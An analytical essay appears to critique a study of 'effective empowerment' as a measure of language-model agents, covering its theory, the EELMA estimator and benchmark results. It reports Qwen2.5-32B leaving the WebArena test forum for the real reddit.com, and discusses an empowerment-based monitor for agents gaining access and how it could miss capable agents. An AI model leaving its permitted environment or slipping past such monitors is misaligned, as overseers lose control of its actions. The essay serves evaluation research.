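*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a general version of this dependence. The paper studies how much power people keep when they work with an AI assistant, but the mathematics applies to any agent. The information that actions carry about a run consists of what the run reveals about the goal and any variation in the actions that the goal doesn't explain. For an agent that pursues each goal without randomness, the second part is zero, so the total can't exceed log₂ N bits for N possible goals. With four goals, the limit is 2 bits for the whole run, no matter how many steps it takes.

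They also prove that revealing a goal is different from achieving it. Suppose someone rewires the menu so that Orders opens Stock, Stock opens Reports, and so on. An agent that follows the labels never reaches its target page, but its clicks still carry 2 bits of information about the target. In a two-goal example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person achieves either goal 90% of the time with a normal interface and never when the outcomes are swapped, but the mutual information is 0.9 bits in both cases.

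### The argument that empowerment guarantees reward

Why, then, would anyone expect effective empowerment to track success? Song and colleagues rely on a theorem by Myers and colleagues, which relates it to the reward an agent earns on average over many possible goals. The theorem treats a goal as a *reward function*, R, which assigns a value to every state. It makes three assumptions:

1. *Rewards spread evenly.* Imagine a fixed amount of reward divided among all the states. Every way of dividing it is equally likely.
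2. *Every state reachable.* The agent has some chance of reaching any state, given enough time.
3. *Noisily rational choice.* The agent usually prefers better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. Its probability of choosing an action is proportional to e^(β × value), where the value is the reward it can expect afterwards. If β is 0 it chooses at random, and if β is very large it nearly always chooses the best action.

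The proof has three steps:

1. If every state is reachable and the horizon is long enough, the direct effect of any one action fades. As in the table above, an early action then predicts the distant future only because both depend on the goal. Information can't grow as it passes through an intermediate link, so the actions carry no more information about the future than they do about the goal: I(a; s\*) ≤ I(a; R).
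2. The actions can reveal the goal only to the extent that the agent responds to it. An agent with β = 0 ignores rewards and reveals nothing. For larger β, Myers and colleagues argue that I(a; R) is at most ((β/e) × J)², where J is the average value the agent achieves over all goals and e is about 2.718.
3. Combining these limits and taking the square root gives the result, for γ close enough to 1:

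√E ≤ (β/e) × J, or equivalently J ≥ (e/β) × √E

Empowerment thus gives a lower bound on the average value. Here E is the sum over a run, and the proof uses *nats*, a unit based on natural logarithms (one bit is 0.693 nats).

### How well the argument applies to real agents

J is what Myers and colleagues call a "soft" value, which adds a bonus to the reward an evaluator would record. Song and colleagues give the bonus at each step as −(1/β) log π(a | s), which is large when the agent's action was unlikely. The theorem doesn't hold without this bonus. Suppose one of two pages is worth 1 and the other 0, with equal odds, and the agent has β = 1. It chooses the better page 73% of the time, and its click carries 0.111 nats of information about which page is better. If J were the reward alone, the limit in step 2 would be (0.731/2.718)², or 0.072 nats, which is less than the 0.111 nats the click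 carries. Including the average bonus of 0.582 raises the limit to 0.233 nats, which is high enough. Because the bonus makes J reward unpredictable behaviour as well as success, a lower bound on J isn't a lower bound on task reward.

The assumption that rewards are spread evenly across states also fits poorly with how people use agents. In the lamp shop's database, Dana Reyes's address could be 21 Elm Street or 21 Elk Street, and under the assumption the two states are equally likely to matter. Real goals concentrate on a few states, and nobody cares about most of the things an agent could change. Myers and colleagues say that other distributions of rewards need a correction term that favours the states most likely to earn a reward. To write that term, an evaluator would have to know which outcomes people tend to want, and the measure was attractive partly because it avoided that kind of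 work.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how misleading empowerment can be without the assumption. In one of their examples, a person has one of four possible goals and three steps to achieve it, and an assistant decides which controls will work. The assistant can enable either seven switches unrelated to the goals or the controls that achieve them. The person gets 9 bits of empowerment from the switches, which achieve none of the goals, and 3.7 bits from the useful controls, which can achieve any of the four. These figures are for maximum empowerment. Effective empowerment is less prone to this error, since the switches add nothing if nobody uses them, but an agent that kept flipping them would still get a higher score.

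Even in environments without useless switches, empowerment and the ability to achieve goals are only loosely related. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random 50-state environments in which every outcome was a possible goal. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score based on how reliably the goals could be achieved. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That is high enough to make empowerment worth testing as a proxy, but the two measures can still rank states quite differently.

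Reachability fails whenever an action is permanent, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file. Step 1 depends on the effect of a single action fading, and a permanent action's effect never fades. For example, suppose the earlier agent with β = 1 can't leave the page it chooses. Over many runs it chooses each page half the time, so its click carries 1 bit about the page it will be on at any later step. According to the theorem, J would have to be at least 2.718 × √0.693, or 2.26, but it is actually 1.31, even with the bonus.

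Myers and colleagues note that the assumption holds automatically if resets can put the agent in any state, but web benchmarks usually reset a site to one fixed starting state. Song and colleagues also draw the later state from the same run as the action, so nothing that happens after a reset enters the calculation.

To rank agents with the theorem, an evaluator would need to know each agent's β. Suppose agent A has an empowerment of 0.5 bits and a β of 16, while agent B has 0.125 bits and a β of 4. The theorem guarantees a J of at least 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B, so B has a quarter of A's empowerment but twice the guarantee. A higher β means that an agent chooses better actions more reliably, yet for a given empowerment it weakens the guarantee. There is no reason to expect two language models with different prompts and scaffolds to have the same β. A language model's mistakes may not follow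 the formula at all. For example, it may repeat the same bad click on every run.

Finally, high empowerment would guarantee a high J if the inequality's assumptions held, but low empowerment doesn't imply a low J. An agent that always clicks Orders when Orders is the only goal has an effective empowerment of 0 and a perfect success rate. Some goals also require an agent to give up options. Salge and colleagues warn that a system built to maximise empowerment won't seek out a goal state with low empowerment. In the lamp shop, the right last step may be to log out, after which the agent can do almost nothing. A low score may therefore come from an incapable agent, a narrow set of goals, or a job that leaves little to decide.

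## Estimating empowerment from text records: the EELMA algorithm

To calculate effective empowerment, we need the probability of each later state, both with and without knowing what the agent did. We could write these probabilities down for the four-link menu because it was simple, but for a real website we have to estimate them from records of what agents saw and did. Song and colleagues wrote an algorithm for this called EELMA ("Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents").

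### Why counting fails on text

The obvious method is to count. If an agent clicked Orders on the menu page 50 times and the orders page followed 45 times, the estimated probability is 45/50. In general,

P(s\* | s, a) ≈ N(s, a, s\*) / N(s, a)

Here N(s, a, s\*) is the number of times state s\* followed action a in state s, and N(s, a) is the number of times the agent took action a in state s.

Counting works if the same states keep coming up and always look the same, but in text they often don't. Song and colleagues give the example of a game in which one observation reads "agent is located at x=2,y=1" and another "agent stands at x,y=2,1". These describe the same position, but a program that compares text counts them as two states. On web pages, a new notification or an extra order changes the text, so most pages appear in the records only once.

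The error can make the estimate too low or too high. If every current page is unique, the records contain only one action for each page, so the action looks perfectly predictable and the estimate is 0 bits. If the menu page recurs but every later page shows the exact time, each later page follows only one recorded click and so seems to identify that click. Four equally popular links would then score 2 bits even if all of them were dead.

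### The four steps

EELMA avoids counting by training a neural network to recognise which later observations go with which earlier ones. It works like this:

1. *Sample triples.* From each run, take an observation, the action that followed, and an observation from a random number of steps later.
2. *Turn the text into vectors.* A pretrained text encoder converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, and a small network compresses the list. Texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors, so two descriptions of one position no longer count as unrelated states.
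3. *Train two scores.* The first, f(s, a, s\*), measures how well a later observation fits the current observation and the action. The second, g(s, s\*), uses only the current observation. Each score is the dot product of a vector for the present and a vector for the later observation.
4. *Subtract and average.* For each triple, subtract the second score from the first. The average difference is the estimate.

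Users of EELMA have to decide which text counts as the observation and which as the action. An agent's record in WebArena also contains its goal and written reasoning. Leaving the goal in the observation would push the estimate towards zero, as explained earlier. Treating the reasoning as part of the action could raise it, because a sentence like "I will open order 1047 and then change the address" reveals more about later pages than the agent's click does.

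Song and colleagues adapted the two scores from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which used them in simple games without text. The training method comes from the earlier *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018), which introduced it for learning useful features of speech, images and text. The network is given one true later observation mixed with false ones and is trained to pick the true one. In EELMA, the false ones come from other runs in the same batch of training examples.

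For a batch of K triples, training maximises this quantity, called InfoNCE:

InfoNCE = the average over i of log [ e^f(s_i, a_i, s\*_i) / ( (1/K) × (e^f(s_i, a_i, s\*_1) + … + e^f(s_i, a_i, s\*_K)) ) ]

The numerator contains the score of the true later observation, and the denominator contains the average over all K candidates. InfoNCE is therefore large when the true observation scores much higher than the other candidates. EELMA trains g the same way, but without the action.

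With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best scores are

f(s, a, s\*) = log [ P(s\* | s, a) / P(s\*) ] + c₁

g(s, s\*) = log [ P(s\* | s) / P(s\*) ] + c₂

P(s\*) is how common the later observation is across the whole dataset. It cancels in the subtraction, so if c₁ and c₂ are equal, f − g is the log ratio in the definition of effective empowerment.

Suppose each of the menu's four pages makes up 1/64 of all later observations in the dataset, the agent clicks each link equally often, and we look one step ahead. If c₁ and c₂ are both zero, the score with the action is log₂ 64, or 6 bits, because the click determines which page appears. Without the action, each page has a 1/4 chance of appearing, so the score is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. The difference is 2 bits, which is the right answer.

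### The cap set by batch size

Another way to get an estimate would be to take the difference between the two InfoNCE values. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that InfoNCE is a lower bound on mutual information, so on average it doesn't exceed the true value. But InfoNCE also can't exceed log K, because the true observation is one of the K candidates in the denominator, which limits the fraction to K. Song and colleagues used batches of 256, which caps InfoNCE at log₂ 256, or 8 bits.

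Raising the cap by one bit means doubling the batch to 512 and computing four times as many scores. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019; a different Song) points out that the number of scores grows with the square of the batch size. It also shows that the variance of two well-known estimators without this cap can grow exponentially with the true mutual information.

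Song and colleagues report average empowerment values below 1 bit, far from the 8-bit cap. However, the cap applies to each InfoNCE value separately, and these can be much larger than their difference because the current page alone usually provides a lot of information about which pages can come next.

On a site 64 times as large, for example, each of the menu's four pages would make up only 1/4,096 of later observations. The true figures would be 12 bits with the action and 10 bits without it, so the difference would still be 2 bits. With a batch of 256 and perfect scores, the two InfoNCE values would be about 7.94 and 7.76 bits. Subtracting them would give 0.18 bits, less than a tenth of the true value.

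EELMA avoids this by subtracting the scores instead. The best possible scores don't depend on the batch size, as Poole and colleagues note, so in principle they can go above 8 bits. A small batch still makes them harder to learn. On the large site, about 78% of batches would include none of the menu's four pages among the false candidates, so those batches wouldn't train the network to tell the four pages apart.

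### Leftover terms

The drawback of using the scores directly is that c₁ and c₂ may not be equal. Picking the true observation depends only on the differences between the candidates' scores, so adding 0.693 to every score that uses the action wouldn't change the network's choices or InfoNCE. But it would raise EELMA's estimate by 0.693 nats, or 1 bit, which is more than any of the averages in the paper.

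Song and colleagues include the leftover terms in their equations as constants but omit them from their final formula. These terms don't have to be constant. Poole and colleagues show that the best score can include any function of the information the network starts from, so in EELMA c₁ could vary with the page and the action, and c₂ with the page. The two scores are trained together and share the network that handles later observations, which may keep the leftover terms similar, but the objective doesn't require this.

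Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that scores trained with InfoNCE shouldn't be used directly in this way. Their fix adds an "anchor", an extra answer meaning that none of the candidates is the true one. To recognise such cases, the network has to learn how high the true candidate should score, not just which candidate scores highest. In the ideal case this removes the leftover term, and it gave the most accurate estimates in their experiments. EELMA could probably use the same fix.

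Dividing by the batch average is simpler and removes the leftover, but it brings back the cap. *ML-PWS* (2025), which estimates mutual information between experimental time series, notes that this average is exact only for an infinitely large batch.

### Negative estimates and limited data

Mutual information can't be negative, but EELMA's estimates sometimes are. In one test on a modified WebArena site, the agent had to find a username and password, then log in. When it typed an invalid password, the average estimate was −0.112 bits. Song and colleagues attribute such values to limited data and approximation error, and advise caution in interpreting them.

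They also describe the estimate as a lower bound that happens to fall below zero. But it is the difference between two lower bounds, which isn't itself a lower bound and can be too high. If the estimate without the action is too low by 0.3 bits and the one with the action is too low by 0.1, the difference is too high by 0.2. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, make a similar point about their own method, which subtracts one entropy estimate from another and guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound. A negative result at least shows that something is wrong, but an equally large error in the other direction would look like a normal score.

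McAllester and Stratos also prove that no estimator can guarantee a lower bound much above 2 ln N + 5 nats from N samples unless it makes assumptions about the data. With 10,000 samples that is about 34 bits, so the limit isn't a practical problem for a quantity below 1 bit.

Ordinary training noise matters more. Song and colleagues trained the estimator three times on each agent's WebArena runs, changing only the random seed. For OpenAI's o3 on the shopping site, the results were 0.600, 0.578 and 0.481 bits. The three results are usually closer together than this, but the gaps between some agents are also small. On the forum site, for example, GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.421 bits and o3 averaged 0.387.

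Song and Ermon propose basic checks for any estimator, such as whether it returns zero for two unrelated quantities. None of the estimators they tried passed all their checks on images. The zero check would be easy to adapt to EELMA by replacing each action with a random label, retraining, and seeing whether the estimate is close to zero.

### Tests in two games

The best evidence that these errors can be small comes from two games with few enough states for counting to work. Song and colleagues collected 800 runs, using GPT-4o-mini in Gridworld and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Tower of Hanoi.

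In Gridworld, the agent has to reach a random square on a 5-by-5 grid with one of three layouts. In the first, fixed boxes confine the agent to two squares. In the second, the agent has an open route between fixed boxes. In the third, the agent is enclosed by boxes that it can push. In the Tower of Hanoi, the agent moves four disks between three rods and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one, which allows 81 configurations.

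In both games, EELMA's estimates for individual states correlated strongly with the counted values. As one would expect, empowerment was lowest for the trapped agent and highest for the one with movable boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, it was higher when the disks were spread out, because more moves were possible. Legal moves scored higher than illegal ones.

The counted values are also estimates from the agents' runs, so they aren't perfectly accurate, but they should be a good reference in games this small.

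### What happened when the text was paraphrased

Since EELMA is meant for varied text, Song and colleagues also had a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reword the game observations as creatively as possible. Their main text reports the typical error for individual states (the root-mean-square error), and an appendix reports the average empowerment. The table combines the two, with all values in bits:

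| Method and text | Gridworld: average | Gridworld: typical error | Hanoi: average | Hanoi: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, original text (reference) | 0.134 | – | 0.295 | – |
| EELMA, original text | 0.149 | 0.056 | 0.223 | 0.158 |
| Counting, paraphrased text | 0.011 | 0.302 | 0.082 | 0.438 |
| EELMA, paraphrased text | 0.155 | 0.048 | 0.025 | 0.127 |

In Gridworld, EELMA did what it was designed to do. Counting collapsed to almost zero, while EELMA's average barely changed.

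The Tower of Hanoi results are hard to reconcile. Paraphrasing slightly reduced EELMA's typical error, yet EELMA's average estimate was over 90% below the true value and less accurate than counting. These results can't both be right if they cover the same states with the same weights, because an average that is off by 0.270 bits implies a typical error of at least 0.270 bits, and the reported one is 0.127. The two results may come from different training runs, or one may give more weight to states that agents visited often.

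An earlier version of the paper said that EELMA "effectively handles" paraphrasing. The later version changes this to "partially handles" and suggests that the rewording may have lost information about the disks. That seems plausible, since one paraphrase describes the disks on a rod as "'quadruple', 'third', 'pair', and 'first'". But web pages also contain many small details that matter, so the failure is a reason for caution about using EELMA on them.

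### Asking a language model instead

Asking a language model to score the agent's empowerment would take much less work. Song and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, giving it a definition of empowerment and a summary of what had happened in each state. Its scores were 10 to 25 times too high, while EELMA's averages were within 28% of the counted values.

This comparison is weaker evidence against the language model than it appears. The prompt specified a score from 0 to 10, not a number of bits, and defined empowerment as the maximum over all ways of acting, whereas EELMA estimates effective empowerment. A score of 2 would mean "minimal influence" on the prompt's scale but look like a huge overestimate next to 0.134 bits. Comparing how the two methods rank the states would have been a fairer test.

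### Encoders, training and cost

A larger text encoder doesn't always make EELMA more accurate. On paraphrased Gridworld text, EELMA's typical error was 0.034 bits with MiniLM-L6-v2 (22 million parameters), 0.054 with E5-Small-v2 (33 million) and 0.045 with E5-Base-v2 (110 million).

The results also depend on how much of the encoder changes during training. When Song and colleagues left E5-Small-v2 unchanged, the error was 0.107 bits, which is large compared with the true average of 0.134. LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone, reduced the error to 0.056. Training the whole encoder, or just its last two layers, caused training to collapse. Song and colleagues suspect that the objective is too sensitive to which examples share a batch when the encoder changes quickly. Other learning rates or batch sizes might prevent the collapse, but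 they left this for future work. *ML-PWS* describes a related problem, in which a batch that is too small makes training unstable.

Training EELMA takes about four hours on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Collecting the runs takes far more computing. With Qwen2.5-72B, the largest open model in the study, 1,600 Gridworld runs took about 24 hours on four of these processors. For WebArena, training the estimator added about 5% to the computing needed to collect the runs.

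The estimates stabilized once EELMA had about half of the available runs, so more data of the same kind probably wouldn't change them much. They could still be wrong, because the leftover terms don't necessarily cancel as runs are added. In the games, comparing the estimates with the counted values would reveal such an error. WebArena has too many different pages for counting, so there is no reference value to check the estimate against.

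## How well empowerment has tracked task success

Song and colleagues predict that agents with higher effective empowerment will earn more reward, averaged over many goals. They tested this in the two games they had used to check EELMA, on WebArena's websites, and on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The results from the games support the prediction well. The evidence from the more realistic tasks is weaker, because it covers few agents and depends on how one measures success.

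Their main measure is *discounted reward*, which gives less credit for slower successes. For example, if a reward of 1 shrinks by 10% per step, a success after 10 steps earns 0.35, one after 20 steps earns 0.12, and a failure earns nothing.

### Reasoning, memory and model size in two games

Song and colleagues collected 1,600 runs of each agent version in Gridworld (a 4-by-4 grid with six movable boxes) and 800 in the Tower of Hanoi. Each run had a random start and a random goal.

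Removing the instruction to think step by step before each move lowered empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent see its previous three responses, instead of none, raised empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits.

Among the open models, empowerment rose with model size for Qwen2.5 but showed no clear pattern for Gemma 3 or Llama. The closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic generally scored higher than the open ones. Across all these comparisons, empowerment correlated strongly with discounted reward. Both also fell when Song and colleagues made the games harder by adding boxes or disks.

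The games suit the prediction unusually well, though. In the Tower of Hanoi, any of the 81 configurations can be the goal, and the agent can reach all of them and undo any move. These conditions nearly match the assumptions of Myers and colleagues' theorem, which ordinary websites don't satisfy. Removing an agent's reasoning is also such a drastic change that many measures would detect it.

### Three models on four websites

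On WebArena, Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four sites: GitLab, the discussion forum (which they call Reddit), the online shop, and the shop's staff website (Shopping Admin). They computed rewards from the benchmark's own tasks, but also gave EELMA runs on extra goals written by a language model. These are the results for the three OpenAI models:

| Site | Model | Empowerment (bits) | Tasks passed | Average steps per success | Discounted reward |
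|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | GPT-4o-mini | 0.417 | 20 of 180 | 19.3 | 0.032 |
| GitLab | GPT-4o | 0.508 | 26 of 180 | 18.3 | 0.063 |
| GitLab | o3 | 0.383 | 22 of 181 | 15.4 | 0.035 |
| Reddit | GPT-4o-mini | 0.421 | 5 of 106 | 21.2 | 0.015 |
| Reddit | GPT-4o | 0.710 | 15 of 106 | 13.6 | 0.054 |
| Reddit | o3 | 0.387 | 18 of 105 | 19.7 | 0.032 |
| Shopping Admin | GPT-4o-mini | 0.356 | 17 of 182 | 17.2 | 0.046 |
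| Shopping Admin | GPT-4o | 0.455 | 27 of 182 | 15.2 | 0.069 |
| Shopping Admin | o3 | 0.362 | 31 of 182 | 20.9 | 0.060 |
| Shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 0.496 | 29 of 187 | 17.8 | 0.070 |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 0.688 | 24 of 187 | 18.4 | 0.066 |
| Shopping | o3 | 0.553 | 28 of 187 | 21.7 | 0.059 |

Song and colleagues report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between empowerment and discounted reward on the first three sites, and a flat relationship on Shopping. They label these figures R_s, their symbol for Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models. But with three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. The reported figures match the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Both can be recomputed from the results above:

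| Site | Ordinary correlation with discounted reward | Rank correlation with discounted reward | Rank correlation with plain success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reddit | 0.86 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shopping Admin | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Shopping | −0.11 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

On GitLab, GPT-4o ranks first in both empowerment and discounted reward, while the other two models swap places. The ordinary correlation is still 0.94 because GPT-4o is well ahead of the other two, whose scores are close together. The high correlations on the first three sites therefore mostly reflect GPT-4o's lead on both measures.

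Three points are weak evidence of a relationship. Three random points from two unrelated quantities would have an ordinary correlation of 0.83 or higher about 19% of the time, and two random rankings of three models would agree completely one time in six. The three sites aren't independent confirmations either, because the same models were used on each.

### Why plain success gives a different answer

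Across all four sites, o3 passed 99 of its 655 tasks, GPT-4o passed 92 and GPT-4o-mini passed 71. Average empowerment was 0.42 bits for o3, 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini. Judged by empowerment alone, o3 would seem no better than GPT-4o-mini, although it passed 39% more tasks.

In pairwise comparisons of the models on each site, the model with higher empowerment earned more discounted reward in 8 of the 12 pairs, compared with the 6 expected from guessing, but had higher task success in only 5.

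Song and colleagues attribute o3's low discounted reward to longer runs. On Reddit, o3 passed more tasks than GPT-4o but took about six more steps per success, so its successes earned an average discounted reward of 0.19, compared with 0.38 for GPT-4o's. Run length also explains the result on Shopping Admin.

This explanation fits GitLab less well, because o3's successful runs there were the shortest of the three. One possible reason is that GPT-4o had some very quick successes, which its average length doesn't show. At a 10% discount per step, one success in 4 steps and another in 32 earn an average of 0.35, while two successes in 18 steps each earn an average of 0.15.

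Discounted reward is a reasonable measure because the theorem concerns it and extra steps take time and cost money. But the lamp shop would probably prefer an agent that takes six more steps and finishes more jobs, at least if the steps cost little. In their plain-language summary, Song and colleagues say that empowerment "reliably predicts" performance on standard tasks, and most readers would take performance to mean simply completing the tasks.

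The reversed rankings are no more conclusive than the favourable ones. On Shopping, the correlation of −1.0 comes from three models that passed 29, 28 and 24 of 187 tasks, and chance could easily change that order. Lù and colleagues also found that WebArena's original graders marked many successful runs as failures, so some differences between the models may come from the grading.

Pooling the sites gives more data points but a weaker correlation. Over all 16 pairs of model and site, including Qwen, the rank correlation between empowerment and discounted reward is 0.39. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.74, which is too narrow because it treats each model's four results as independent. For the 12 pairs in the table, the rank correlation is 0.43 with discounted reward and 0.10 with plain success.

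### Two ways the measure failed on the web

Song and colleagues suggest that reasoning was the bottleneck on Shopping, but this remains unproven. In one task, the agent must find the price range of a Canon photo printer. It may move around the shop easily, which gives it high empowerment, but still compare the prices incorrectly. Average empowerment was indeed higher on Shopping than on the other sites. However, o3, which OpenAI trained specifically to reason, passed 28 tasks, one fewer than GPT-4o-mini. If reasoning were the main obstacle, o3 should have had an advantage.

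In 43 of its 106 Reddit runs, Qwen2.5-32B left WebArena's copy of the forum, more than twice as often as any other model. It made 130 visits to the real reddit.com and 41 to Reddit's help site. Song and colleagues call this "jailbreaking", but they describe it as confusion between the copy and the original. The model's clicks there still determined which pages it saw next, so they could carry plenty of information, but they couldn't complete tasks on the test forum.

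Researchers who train agents to maximise empowerment have a similar problem. Ji, Lin and colleagues warn in *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) that an agent may gain empowerment by changing "controllable but meaningless variables". In the survival game Crafter, they therefore measured only control over the agent's inventory. If they had included its health, a skill for losing health would also have counted as control. An evaluator could likewise ignore pages outside the test site, but that would mean deciding in advance which effects matter.

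### Customer service in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each one, the agent deals with a customer played by GPT-4, which follows instructions the agent can't see. The agent gets a written company policy and tools for looking up and changing records in a database.

In one retail task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per order. Mei prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The agent has to tell her the two amounts and return the bottle.

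The grader computes

r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, in this case "54.04" and "41.64". The agent fails if either is 0. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass without following the policy, for instance by returning the bottle before the customer has confirmed.

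The pass^k measure also comes from their paper. In their tests, GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of passing the same task eight times in a row was about 25%.

Song and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, which passed 28% to 34% of the airline tasks and 3% to 7% of the retail tasks. They treat the airline results as support for empowerment and the retail results as a failure. Across the six combinations of model size and task set, the rank correlation between empowerment and discounted reward was 0.71. Random orderings of six points would give a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time.

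The correlation of 0.71 is hard to interpret because it mixes the two domains. All three models did much better on airline tasks than on retail tasks. If empowerment was also higher on all the airline tasks, the rank correlation over six points would average 0.77 even if empowerment ranked the models at random within each domain. The observed 0.71 therefore doesn't show that empowerment distinguishes better models from worse ones within a domain.

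### The agent that does nothing

The airline scores are also a doubtful measure of ability. The agent that returns empty responses passes the 38% of airline tasks that are deliberately impossible, and Zhu and colleagues found that it also passes 6% of the retail tasks. All three Qwen models scored below this idle agent on airline tasks, and their retail scores ranged from below its 6% to above it.

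The Qwen models could still have been useful. An agent that solves 11 of the 31 possible airline tasks and correctly refuses 5 of the 19 impossible ones scores 32%, which is less than the idle agent's 38%, but it solves 11 tasks that the idle agent can't. Stronger models have also scored below 38%. Using a single general-purpose scaffold, Kapoor and colleagues measured 30% for GPT-5 and 20% for o3, though Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%.

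We don't know what the small differences between the Qwen models' pass rates represent. The rates range from 28% to 34%, a gap of three tasks out of 50. A model could pass three more tasks by solving more problems or by leaving the database alone more often, and only solving more problems would normally involve more influence over the environment.

The idle agent is also a clear counterexample to the prediction, since it has zero empowerment but a higher airline score than any of the three Qwen models. Even if empowerment ranked those models perfectly, adding the idle agent would change the rank correlation from 1.0 to −0.2. A fairer test would leave out the tasks that an idle agent passes.

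The successor benchmark, τ²-bench, still has this fault. *Veritas* (2026) identifies 23 airline tasks on which doing nothing earns full marks. That would be 46% of the base set of 50 airline tasks described in *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026). A March 2026 release added requirements graded by a language model to 40 retail tasks, but kept the same kinds of checks for airline tasks.

### Invalid actions and simpler measures

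On the retail tasks, the Qwen models' rewards were so close to zero that they could hardly separate the models. Song and colleagues found that smaller models made a wider variety of invalid actions without completing more tasks. In the lamp shop, an agent might look up order 9999 and read "order 9999 not found", then try order 8888 and get the matching error. Each request helps predict the text that follows, so EELMA, which works from text, could count this as influence even though the database hasn't changed.

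Simpler measures of varied behaviour have more trouble with such agents. Song and colleagues compared empowerment with five of them:

- *Visitation entropy* is high if the agent spreads its visits evenly over many states.
- *Action entropy* is high if its actions are varied.
- *State coverage* measures how much of the environment it reaches.
- *Trajectory length* is the number of steps it takes.
- *Unique-state ratio* is the share of visited states that are distinct.

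The table shows each measure's rank correlation with discounted reward:

| Measure | τ-bench (6 points) | WebArena (16 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Unique-state ratio | 0.60 | −0.38 |
| State coverage | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| Action entropy | −0.54 | 0.09 |
| Trajectory length | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Visitation entropy | −0.71 | 0.16 |

Empowerment has the highest correlation with task success on both benchmarks, and it is the only measure whose correlation is positive on both. This is probably the best evidence that EELMA measures something more useful than how randomly an agent acts. An agent that clicks at random has high action entropy, but its early clicks do little to predict where it will be much later.

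Still, the margins are uncertain. The confidence interval for empowerment's 0.39 easily includes visitation entropy's 0.16. On τ-bench, swapping two neighbouring models in a ranking can turn 0.71 into 0.60, the figure for the unique-state ratio. Song and colleagues call the τ-bench correlations descriptive because they combine a domain where the measure worked with one where it failed.

### The login study

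Song and colleagues also used empowerment to look for important moments within a run, such as when an agent gains access to something. They changed the Shopping Admin site so that agents started logged out. To do any of the 182 tasks, an agent had to find a page listing usernames and passwords, then enter the right ones.

GPT-4o logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember one previous step. Without that memory, it failed in all 20 of its runs. GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182, even with the memory. These are the average empowerment estimates for what GPT-4o typed:

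| Entry | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Username | 0.448 bits (458 entries) | 0.170 bits (22 entries) |
| Password | 0.210 bits (244 entries) | −0.152 bits (265 entries) |
| Both together | 0.365 bits (702 entries) | −0.127 bits (287 entries) |

(Averaging within each run first gives somewhat different figures.)

The difference for passwords is statistically significant, but the difference for usernames could be due to chance because so few usernames were invalid. The significance test overstates the certainty because it treats every entry as independent, although many came from the same run. Still, a gap of 0.36 bits over about 500 password entries is promising for a method that was given no information about what a password is.

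It's less clear that the method detected a gain in access. A valid username doesn't let anyone in by itself, yet valid usernames scored higher than valid passwords. The estimates for individual actions may partly reflect how predictable the rest of the run becomes once the agent starts to log in.

The definition of empowerment doesn't give successful logins a higher value either. Suppose half of all password entries are valid, and we look only at the next page. A valid password raises the probability of the staff page from 50% to 100%, which is worth 1 bit, and an invalid password does the same for an error page. The higher estimates for valid passwords may come from looking further ahead, since an agent that fails can try again and end up on the same pages as one that succeeded immediately.

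A monitor based on this measure could also miss the most capable agents. If an agent always entered the correct password, the entry would be predictable, so its true empowerment would be zero, however much access it gave. The measure needs variety in what the agent does, which GPT-4o's failed attempts provided.

An empowerment threshold low enough to catch logins may also flag many harmless clicks. On the ordinary Shopping Admin site, GPT-4o averaged 0.455 bits over all its actions, compared with 0.365 bits for valid login entries, though the two figures come from different versions of the site and aren't strictly comparable. Song and colleagues propose the method for preliminary screening. A useful test of that would report how many ordinary actions a person would have to review for each real gain in access.

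WebArena's standard prompt gives the address of the page with the passwords, and the agent needed to log in to do its job, so it wasn't breaking in. The study therefore supports using empowerment to find influential actions in a familiar setting, but it doesn't test whether the method would detect an agent gaining unexpected access.

### No replications so far

No other group has published a replication of these results, and no one has published tests on models released in 2026. Ellis and colleagues cite the correlation between empowerment and task performance, but they used empowerment to train coding assistants and didn't retest the correlation. Ji and colleagues trained agents in games and simulated robotics, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues studied the theory.

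The newest model in Song and colleagues' web study is o3, from April 2025. The study's three OpenAI models passed between 11% and 15% of the WebArena tasks, while the best agent listed by Steel.dev has passed 74.3%. Empowerment could track task success more closely among capable agents, whose actions are more often directed at a goal, or less closely if the agents become so consistent that their actions are easy to predict.

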